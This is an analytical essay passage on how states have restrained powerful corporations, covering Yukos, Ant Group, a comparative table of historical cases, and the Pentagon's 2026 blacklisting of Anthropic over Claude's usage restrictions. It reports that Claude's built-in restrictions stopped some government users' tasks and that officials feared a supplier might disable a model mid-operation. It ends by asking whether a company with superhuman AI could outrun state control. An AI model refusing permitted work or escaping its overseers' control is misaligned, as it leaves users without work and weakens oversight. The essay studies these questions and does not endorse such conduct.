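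Russia is also appealing the English ruling. On October 22 the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In Washington, a judge is considering whether to pause the US enforcement case until an appeals court decides a similar case.

### Jack Ma and Ant Group

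Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, and controlled Ant Group, which ran Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users. At a conference in Shanghai on October 24, 2020, Ma accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral, and said regulators were stifling innovation.

Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, at a price that valued the whole company at a little over $310 billion. On November 2 regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules for online lending. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was to begin. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

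The regulators had a serious concern, which was that Ant had an incentive to lend too freely. It arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans but kept only around 2 percent of its lending on its own books. Ant chose the borrowers and took a fee, while banks and other investors supplied the rest of the money and bore nearly all the losses from defaults. The draft rules would have made online lenders supply at least 30 percent of the money they lent jointly with banks. But officials had known about this arrangement for years, and the securities regulator had cleared the offering less than two weeks earlier, so the speech probably explains the timing better than a sudden discovery of risk.

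In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.75 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. The authorities also made Ant reorganize its finance business under closer central bank supervision. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, reducing his share of the votes from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Six months later regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries another 7.1 billion yuan.

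The government also banned most for-profit school tutoring and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after Didi sold shares in New York. Ma largely disappeared from public view in China until February 2025, when he shook Xi's hand at a televised meeting of business leaders.

### What happened to investment

Treisman found that the oligarchs ran their oil companies well once they had secured control. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the companies the oligarchs had bought, 46 percent at those the old managers had bought and 15 percent at three state companies. Yukos spent $1.1 billion on exploration and drilling in the first ten months of 2003, more than any other Russian oil company and over twice what it had spent in all of 1998. The oligarchs' companies had more room to improve because they started out less productive, but Treisman's figures still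 contradict the belief that the new owners simply stripped their companies of assets.

Growth in Russia's total oil output fell from about 11 percent in 2003 to under 3 percent in 2005. The attack on Yukos probably contributed by making private owners wary of long-term projects, as foreign companies had become after the nationalizations of the 1970s. But Russia also raised its oil export taxes in 2004, and companies had already made the easiest improvements to old Soviet fields. The slowdown alone does not show how much each factor mattered.

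Alibaba's investors lost far more than the fine, as the company's value fell from over $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later. China's pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and new competitors explain part of this fall. But from 2023 the government promised technology companies support and more predictable rules, evidently because it thought it had frightened private business too much. Beijing could discipline Alibaba quickly, but it still wanted the company's engineers and founders to keep investing, and it could not compel that as easily as Russia could keep oil flowing from a seized field.

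### Public authority or a ruler's power?

Dalrymple cites Beijing's campaign and the fall of the East India Company as proof that states can control corporations. Putin's defenders make a similar argument about the oligarchs, who had bought state property in rigged auctions, avoided tax and used television to choose presidents. They say the government recovered authority that Yeltsin had let private owners take.

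The view that the state reclaimed power for the public is right only if the state applied the same rules to friendly owners as to critics, and if the recovered power went to institutions that citizens or courts could check. The opposing view, that private power passed to the ruler, requires evidence that obedient owners kept their companies after doing the same things as critics, and that people close to the ruler gained from the seizures.

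Russia recovered some public power. Parliament raised oil taxes that the companies' allies had resisted, and the money helped to repay the state's foreign debt. However, Sibneft, like Khodorkovsky's company, had cut its taxes by booking profits in low-tax regions. Sibneft's main owner, Abramovich, cooperated with the Kremlin, and in 2005 Gazprom paid about $13 billion for a controlling stake. By then, Khodorkovsky was in prison and his company was heading for bankruptcy. The television channels stopped criticizing the president, so they did not become more accountable to the public.

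China's case is closer to ordinary regulation than Russia's. The competition authority fined both Alibaba and Meituan, a food delivery company, for exclusive dealing. Alibaba's shareholders kept their company, and there is no evidence that Xi's associates received it. But Ma lost power to officials whom Chinese citizens cannot remove, and no independent court reviewed the decision to halt Ant's offering. The same leadership that began the campaign decided when to relax it, so companies learned to follow the leadership's attitude as closely as the law.

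### Loyal owners lose their companies too

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, loyal owners have often not been safe from the state, as they should have been if Putin had been enforcing a bargain with politically ambitious ones. In June 2026 the Interior Ministry said that the state had confiscated assets worth 550 billion rubles ($7.59 billion) linked to Vadim Moshkovich, founder of the farming company Rusagro. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) calls it apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave. Moshkovich, who had met Putin at the Kremlin on the day of the invasion, now faces up to 15 years in prison for fraud and bribery. The state also took the assets of Konstantin Strukov, a gold mining billionaire whom Putin had decorated.

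NV's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the total value of the companies affected at more than 7 trillion rubles, about $84 billion. The law requires the state to sell confiscated property to the highest bidder, but more than 90 percent goes to state corporations or Putin's longtime friends, according to Arnold Khachaturov, who heads a research center on Russia. These two outcomes differ because a state corporation's profits can at least reach the budget. But Russia's president also has great influence over who runs the state corporations, and no independent court or parliament checks his choices.

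The seizures may be slowing. Kommersant (2026) reports that the law firm NSP counted 980 billion rubles in court-ordered seizures between January and August 2026, down from 2 trillion in the same months of 2025. Moscow's AK&M agency calculates that seizures accounted for 40 percent of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2024. But that share can rise even when seizures fall, because it also goes up when private companies make fewer deals and when the state resells what it took earlier.

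NSP also found that prosecutors were relying less on flaws in the old privatizations and more on accusations of corruption. They can bring such accusations against owners who never took part in the auctions of the 1990s, so these cases are less and less about correcting what happened under Yeltsin. Much of the motive now seems to be raising money for the war. In October 2026, reports emerged that Russia's richest businessmen, alarmed by the seizures, had "voluntarily" given hundreds of billions of rubles to the state budget.

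## Governments and AI companies, 2023–2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable AI models of its time. When the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic sued in two independent courts on March 9, 2026, a recourse that Ant Group lacked in China. The lawsuits have made public much of the two sides' private correspondence.

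### The Pentagon's terms

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed, most of which neither side disputes.

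In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first use, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the law already limits the military and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" wording.

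Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

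On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. In the supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

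### One designation under two laws

Hegseth had used two laws with similar wording, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Which court ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
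| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued instead that there was a lack of "trust", citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she struck down the designation under the 2010 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's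 order to contractors.

The government had already retreated from the order to contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

The Pentagon had a much easier case under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

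Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. The definition, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This removed a weakness in the government's case, the lack of any evidence of malice, which had met with skepticism at the May hearing according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas answered the point that Anthropic cannot reach installed models by saying that the Pentagon will need newer versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them.

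That is the majority's best argument, because a buyer of AI depends on the maker's future choices as well as the product it already has. The incidents are weaker evidence. The operation was reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

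Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

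Her warning is persuasive because nearly every software company decides what its product will not do. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, but ending the contract would not have removed Claude from the products that contractors build for the military. The majority thought the secretary could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

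The two courts agree more than their results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the courts disagree about motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin's evidence of retaliation is strongest for the February 27 orders, which affected agencies and business unrelated to weapons, whereas Katsas was reviewing a narrower measure.

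The exclusion has stayed in force. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military procurement during a war. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

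### The threat of compulsion

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He was therefore prepared to treat Anthropic as either dangerous to national security or essential to it.

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had also used the Defense Production Act, but only to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Trump later rescinded the order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks that Hegseth had the much stronger powers of Title I in mind. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) argues that what the act allows depends on which of three things the government demanded.

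The first is priority over other customers, which the act clearly allows. But the government already had access to Claude, so priority would not have settled anything.

A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product. Federal rules normally let a company reject a compulsory order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government, though officials have barely used it since the Korean War.

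Finally, the government might have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions. Rozenshtein considers this the weakest demand, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the act does not clearly let the president order a company to create one. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help investigators unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a vaguer law there. If training a model is a form of expression, the order might also violate the First Amendment. The government would also need Anthropic's own researchers to do the retraining, and they could quit.

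Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court has ruled on any of this. Rozenshtein points out that such a threat can work without a lawsuit if it frightens the company enough. Anthropic did not give in, but other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, but the administration was still using it in October, when the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The money came from the act's subsidy powers, so the announcement suggests that the act was still operating but does not establish that Congress had renewed the Title I powers that Hegseth threatened to use, or on what terms. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that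 presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for steering the economy.

### Stopping a release

The government got its fastest result with an export order, which led Anthropic to disable two of its models within hours on June 12, 2026. The government withdrew the order on June 30. It also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit GPT-5.6.

An order like this can work quickly because most customers reach a commercial model through servers that the company controls or rents, where it can cut off access at once. The government needed nobody to run the models because it only wanted them switched off. But it did not take anything over, so Anthropic still had the models, the staff and the knowledge to build more. The order lasted 18 days. The episode shows why the Pentagon might fear a sudden shutdown, although that danger applies to models on a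 company's own servers and not to copies installed on military systems.

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It reportedly wanted a small team, working with the agency, to do any further work. On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

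The companies' caution suggests that a government can achieve a lot by asking. However, officials learned of these weaknesses from the companies that found them. A request to stop research is also harder to check than an order to switch off a public service, because outsiders can see when a service is unavailable but not what a laboratory is working on.

### Proposals for public ownership

Trump has talked about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly offered 5 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders has made his own ownership proposal. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders have gone further and argued for nationalization. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, oppose government ownership.

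A 5 percent stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control. The government's much larger stake in the Second Bank of the United States did not stop Nicholas Biddle from defying Andrew Jackson. A stake can also make a government more reluctant to regulate. If it owned 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $5 billion on paper. The East India Company's payments to the British Treasury created a similar conflict of interest.

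Full nationalization would remove the private owners' power to refuse. It would also give control of the models to the same officials who wanted Anthropic's restrictions gone, so whether the public gained would depend on what Congress and the courts allowed those officials to do. The government would also have to persuade the researchers to stay. Saudi Arabia persuaded Aramco's staff to stay, but an oil field stays productive much longer than an AI model stays competitive.

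### Obedience and dependence

Most people who received an order obeyed it at once. On the day of Trump's post, the agency that manages federal personnel blocked access to Claude, and the main federal purchasing agency suspended all of Anthropic's models. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

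Yet within two months the government was again working with the company it had blacklisted. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would provide its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on it. Lin cites news reports from around then that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos. In May the Pentagon was still defending the blacklisting in court.

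These positions are not entirely contradictory. A model might be acceptable for finding software flaws but too restricted for combat. The designation also never covered civilian agencies, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. The government probably wanted Anthropic's model because it was the best available for the job.

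William Dalrymple, who compares AI companies with the East India Company, argues that states can master them too. The speed with which Anthropic switched off its models in June supports him. But much of Parliament's leverage over the Company came from charter renewals, and no frontier AI company has a charter that expires. The British government also never had to ask the Company to help protect government secrets.

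## What the successful cases had in common

Parliament took 91 years to end the East India Company's rule, while Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share offering in ten days. The table compares the main cases by the state's legal authority, force, backers and ability to replace the company, and by the event that triggered action. "Not needed" means the state never tried to run the business itself. Years run from the first serious attempt to the result.

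| Case | Legal authority | Superior force | Able to replace it | Main backers | Trigger | Years | Compensation | Who held the power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Yes, through charter renewals | In Britain, and by 1858 in India | Yes, by keeping its staff | Ministers, rival merchants | Insolvency in 1772, rebellion in 1857 | 91 | Annuity and buyout, from Indian taxes | Public in Britain, foreign ruler in India |
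| Second Bank | Yes, expiring charter | Yes | For deposits, not for restraining credit | State banks, opponents of paper money | Early recharter bill | 7 | None | Public (spread among state banks) |
| Standard Oil | Ohio no, federal government yes | Yes | Not needed | Rival refiners, crude producers, press | Kansas price cuts, rebate report | 21 | None | Public, slowly |
| US railroads, 1917 | Yes, by statute | Yes | Only with their managers | War administration, rail unions | War, blocked ports | Under 1 | About $900 million a year | Back to owners |
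| Montgomery Ward | Yes, on appeal | Yes | Only partly | Labor board, union | Strikes | About 1 | None | Back to owners |
| US steel mills, 1952 | No | Yes | Only with their managers | Steelworkers' union | Strike threat in wartime | Failed in 2 months | None | Back to owners |
| IG Farben | Yes, by occupation | Yes | Partly, through German trustees | Allied antitrust officials | Defeat in 1945 | 7 | Shares in successors | Public (spread among successors) |
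| Zaibatsu | Yes, by occupation | Yes | Yes, with salaried managers | US reformers, younger managers | Defeat in 1945 | 2 | Cash, eroded by inflation | Successor groups, without the families |
| Mexican oil | Yes | No, but nobody invaded | Barely | Oil workers | Companies defied a wage ruling | Under 1 | $29 million to US firms, $81.5 million plus interest to Mexican Eagle | Public in form, under a dominant party |
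| Iranian oil, 1951 | Yes | No | No | Nationalists in parliament | Better Saudi deal | Failed in 2 | None before the coup | Back to foreign companies |
| Libyan oil | Yes | No, but nobody invaded | Yes, with new buyers | Military government | Tight oil market | 3 | Partial, disputed | Ruler |
| Aramco | Yes | No, but nobody invaded | Yes, by keeping its staff | Royal government | Tight oil market | 7 | Full purchase | Ruler |
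| AT&T | Yes | Yes | Not needed | MCI, equipment makers | Blocked connections | 35, from the 1949 suit | None | Public, partly undone by mergers |
| Microsoft | Yes, but no breakup | Yes | Not needed | Netscape, Sun, state governments | Campaign against Netscape | 4 | None | Mostly the company |
| Google | Yes, but no forced sales | Yes | Not needed | Both parties' administrations, states | None obvious | 5 for search, appeals pending | None | Mostly the company so far |
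| Meta | Not established at trial | Yes | Not needed | Both parties' administrations | None obvious | 5, appeal pending | None | The company |
| Yukos | Yes, with compliant courts | Yes | Yes, staff and wells stayed | Kremlin officials, Rosneft | Owner's political challenge | 1 for the main unit | None, $50 billion award unpaid | Ruler |
| Ant and Alibaba | Yes, without court review | Yes | Not needed | Party leaders, regulators | Jack Ma's speech | 2 | None | Ruler |
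| Anthropic | Upheld under one law, rejected under another | Yes | Partly | Pentagon leaders | Refusal of contract terms | Under 1, unresolved | None | Unsettled |
| IBM, 1969–1982 | Never established | Yes | Not needed | Justice Department | None obvious | 13, then dropped | None | The company |
| US oil companies, 1973–1981 | Never established | Yes | Not needed | 45 senators, angry motorists | High fuel prices | 8, then dismissed | None | The companies |

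### Comparing cases that differ in one condition

The two Microsoft rulings are nearly a clean test of whether judicial support matters. A judge ordered the company's breakup in June 2000, and an appeals court threw the order out in June 2001, though the company, the law and the evidence of its conduct were the same. The change of administration affected only what happened afterwards. The steel mills case supports the same conclusion. Truman had to return the mills because no statute authorized him to take them, whereas Wilson had a statute when he took the railroads. Courts in Russia and China could not block the state in this way. A state therefore seems to need the consent of whoever can block its orders, which includes judges only where they are independent.

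Mexico and Iran differed in whether the state could run and sell what it took. Both faced a boycott, but Mexico could sell much of its oil at home, while Iran's exports fell almost to nothing. Washington also pressed the companies to settle with Mexico but helped to overthrow Iran's government. Iran in 1951 and Libya in 1971 are a somewhat better comparison, because BP threatened to sue buyers both times and Libya found buyers anyway. But Western governments had also become less willing to use force by then, so these cases can't show whether Iran failed for lack of customers or for lack of protection against a coup.

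A state can also build a replacement for a corporation's capacity before curbing its power. The US government built aluminum plants during the Second World War, when Alcoa was the only American producer of the metal. It later transferred much of this capacity to two rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser. *Failed Expectations* (Kovacic 1989) credits this with helping to erode Alcoa's monopoly. The courts had found that Alcoa violated the Sherman Act, but they never broke the company up.

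Political will weakened in Japan in 1948, while the occupying army and its legal powers stayed the same. Before then, the occupation had dissolved the top holding companies and taken the controlling families' shares. Afterwards, it split only 11 of the 325 companies it had designated. Some of the 325 would probably have stayed whole anyway, since the list was very broad and an operating company is harder to divide than a holding company.

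The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 gives better evidence of the effect of political will. *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2020) points out that the Sherman Act, Congress, the courts and even the attorney general stayed the same when Theodore Roosevelt took over. Shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell by an average of 6.2 percent after the shooting. They regained most of the loss when doctors predicted a full recovery, then fell again four days later on the news that McKinley was near death. Fear of unrest should already have affected prices on the first day, so the second fall probably reflected what investors expected of Roosevelt. Recently merged firms lost the most. The firms whose shares had fallen furthest on the bad news about McKinley's health also did worse than others when Roosevelt announced his first antitrust suit.

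Success therefore seems to require legal authority accepted by everyone who could block the state, and leaders who want the result for long enough to get it. The second condition is partly circular, because historians often judge how much leaders wanted something by whether they persisted. The McKinley study avoids this problem because investors knew Roosevelt's views before he did anything as president.

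A state can succeed without superior force. Mexico and Libya took oil fields from companies based in much stronger countries, though they needed those countries to hold back. A state needs replacement capacity only if it wants the service to continue under its own control. Jackson never replaced the Second Bank's restraint on credit. Compensation helps but is not necessary. Saudi Arabia paid for its oil company and Russia did not pay for Yukos, but both kept the oil. The cases are not enough to separate the effect of backers from that of triggers, because most of them, including several failures, had both.

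The five questions also leave out how easily a company can be divided. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, Crandall (2001) found 63 federal monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that ended in a divestiture or dissolution. In 43, separate firms had coordinated their prices, and in 17 the company had grown by merger. Only three divided a single firm that had done neither. One of the three was AT&T, whose local companies were already separate corporations. Standard Oil and IG Farben broke up largely into businesses that had once been independent. By contrast, the judge in a case against United Shoe Machinery refused to divide the company because it had only one plant.

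### Two failures from the 1970s

American oil companies faced furious customers in the 1970s, and the government had plenty of power over them. In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission accused the eight largest of jointly maintaining a monopoly. Two years later, 45 senators voted to make the leading companies split up their stages of production. In 1976 a Senate committee voted eight to seven to approve a bill that would have confined each of the twenty largest to either producing oil, transporting it, or refining and selling it. One of the eight who voted for the bill said he would oppose it in the full Senate, and the bill never reached the floor.

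The commission's case went no better. After eight years of pretrial work, both sides agreed they needed several more years to finish exchanging evidence, and the commission dismissed the case in 1981. A lawyer for one of the companies put the total cost at almost $100 million. Eight competing firms are a harder target than one monopolist, which may explain part of the failure, but a crisis and public anger were not enough to make the case succeed.

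The Justice Department's suit against IBM lasted from 1969 to 1982. The trial took 700 days and produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript. According to Crandall, by the end IBM no longer sold any product it had offered when the suit began and was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers. IBM kept its structure but lost much of its power to competitors.

### Crisis and scandal

Business usually gets its way on economic regulation because few voters follow the details, a pattern the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls "quiet politics". Scandals can draw voters' attention. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in six countries, some of whom read news coverage of real bank scandals. These readers wanted stricter financial regulation than the other respondents. A later round with different scandals found the same effect overall, though the results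 matched the first round in only four of the six countries.

These experiments measure only opinion. The best evidence that scandals also change laws comes from 2010, when a Senate hearing publicized emails in which staff at the bank Goldman Sachs disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Culpepper says in an interview, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), that Republican opposition to the Dodd-Frank financial reform crumbled within days. The senators still disliked the bill, but they did not want to be seen defending Goldman.

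Other scandals had little effect. In 2015 reporters revealed that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately in the late 1970s, and American climate policy hardly changed. Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that voters respond to scandals on unfamiliar issues but follow their party on familiar ones, such as climate change. Cryptocurrency was unfamiliar too, yet the collapse of the exchange FTX produced no such demand for regulation. They attribute this to left-leaning media blaming weak rules while right-leaning media blamed the founder's morals. That is plausible, but adding a new condition for each failure makes a theory hard to test. Lee concedes that across all scandals the average effect "might not be that big".

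Reforms passed after a scandal can also weaken over time. In 2018 Congress exempted more banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. After companies began weakening California's 2018 privacy law, Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had campaigned for privacy rules there, put a new law to a referendum in 2020. To slow further weakening, it allowed amendments only if they strengthened the law. About 56 percent of voters approved it.

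In the older cases, crises that weakened the company mattered more than outrage. The long trial of Warren Hastings exposed the East India Company's abuses but did not reduce its power. Parliament gained real control when the Company needed a loan, and full control after its largest army mutinied.

### Rivals and ambitious leaders

Business rivals supported most of the successful American cases. State banks wanted the Second Bank gone, independent refiners testified against Standard Oil, and MCI needed access to AT&T's local lines. Kovacic adds that the first wave of antitrust suits drew support from farmers and small businesses that the new combinations had displaced. Rivals are useful to the state because they know how the company treats its competitors, and they keep paying lawyers after the public loses interest.

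But a state can act without help from a company's rivals. Mexico's takeover grew out of a labor dispute, and the Allies had military reasons for breaking up the zaibatsu. A dominant company can also give potential rivals a reason to defend it, as Google did by paying phone makers to make its search engine the default.

Leaders may start a fight because they expect to gain from it. Mahdavi's finding that rulers lasted longer after nationalizing oil supports this, as does Putin's capture of the television channels. However, Jackson's vote share shrank after his bank veto, and Truman gained nothing from the steel seizure. Leaders' interests explain which companies they target better than whether they succeed. For example, Khodorkovsky lost Yukos, while the state bought out the more cooperative Roman Abramovich.

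### Why American enforcement declined

*The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) shows that antitrust enforcement fell sharply after the 1970s. If public anger drove policy, enforcement should have increased. The Justice Department brought an average of 21 cases a year against Fortune 500 companies between 1955 and 1979, and six a year between 1980 and 1997. Its cases over monopolization and related practices fell from at least 221 in the first period to 22 in the second. Criminal cases nearly tripled, but most were against smaller firms for fixing prices.

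Voters had not asked for weaker antitrust law. In 1959, 38 percent of Americans agreed that many of the largest companies should be broken up for the good of the country, and by 1981 the figure was 53 percent. Lancieri and colleagues read every major party platform in presidential elections since 1932 and found only two that proposed weakening antitrust law. Both were Republican platforms from losing campaigns in the 1990s, and both proposals concerned health care. Unelected judges and regulators made nearly all the important changes, and few had expressed doubts about antitrust law at their confirmation hearings.

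Lancieri and colleagues conclude that the Chicago school's ideas about antitrust prevailed because big business promoted them. The usual explanation is that economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago persuaded officials that much of the old enforcement harmed consumers. Lancieri and colleagues reply that by the 1990s many economists had moved on to theories more favorable to enforcement, yet the courts barely followed.

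The evidence against popular demand as an explanation is strong, but the evidence for business influence is more indirect, based largely on who benefited and on ruling out other explanations. Winning platforms mentioned antitrust and monopoly much less after 1980, so voters may have supported enforcement without caring much about it. Eleanor Fox, a law professor who reviewed the study for the website ProMarket, accepts that corporate influence ran deep but disputes the suggestion that judges and regulators hid their intentions.

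Another possible explanation is that the failed suits of the 1970s gave officials a legitimate reason to bring fewer, since they had watched the IBM and oil cases last a decade. Kovacic nevertheless predicted in 1989 that breakups would return as a serious policy goal, because each earlier wave of suits had followed years of lax enforcement. The government did later seek to break up Google and Meta, though neither company has yet had to break up.

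### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Twenty-one cases are too few to separate the effects of this many conditions, and the cases are not independent. The same Allied program covered IG Farben and the zaibatsu, and other oil exporters learned from Iran's defeat.

Famous cases also make success look more common than it was. Kovacic counted 145 federal suits against monopolies between 1890 and 1988, of which only 34 ended in substantial divestiture. Even these counts include only cases the government chose to bring, so they leave out companies that officials never challenged, perhaps because those companies were too powerful. A complete test would need a list of every overmighty corporation, including those that no state seriously tried to restrain, and nobody has compiled one.

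Many of the companies were also weakening before the state won. Standard Oil was already losing market share, which is why Crandall doubts that the breakup added much, though he was a consultant to Microsoft when he wrote this. The East India Company had stopped trading 25 years before it lost India, and Japan's defeat in the Second World War had weakened the zaibatsu. However, the Second Bank was sound and profitable when Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter, and Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer when police arrested its owner.

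## Would these conditions hold against a company with superhuman AI?

Every company in the earlier cases depended on human managers, who could plan no faster than the officials opposing them. A company with superhuman AI could put millions of AI planners, lawyers and engineers to work at once, and could improve them before a court had time to consider a complaint against it. No such company exists yet, so the arguments about one are forecasts, mostly by people who already worry about AI.

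### Legal authority and force

A government currently has power over almost everything that a frontier AI company on its territory needs. The data centers stand on land it governs and draw power from grids it regulates, and some of the researchers need its visas to stay. The blogger jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab for a few years, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials could steer chip deliveries toward a more compliant rival, speed up visas for the rival's staff, or seize a working data center and give it to the rival. New chip orders would take months or years to have an effect, but a capable rival could be using an existing data center within weeks. Data centers are as hard to move as oil wells, so the obsolescing bargain applies to them.

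Such powers can look weak until a government uses them. On June 2, 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only limits on the race among AI companies were financial and physical. Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that enforcing a nationality rule on a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

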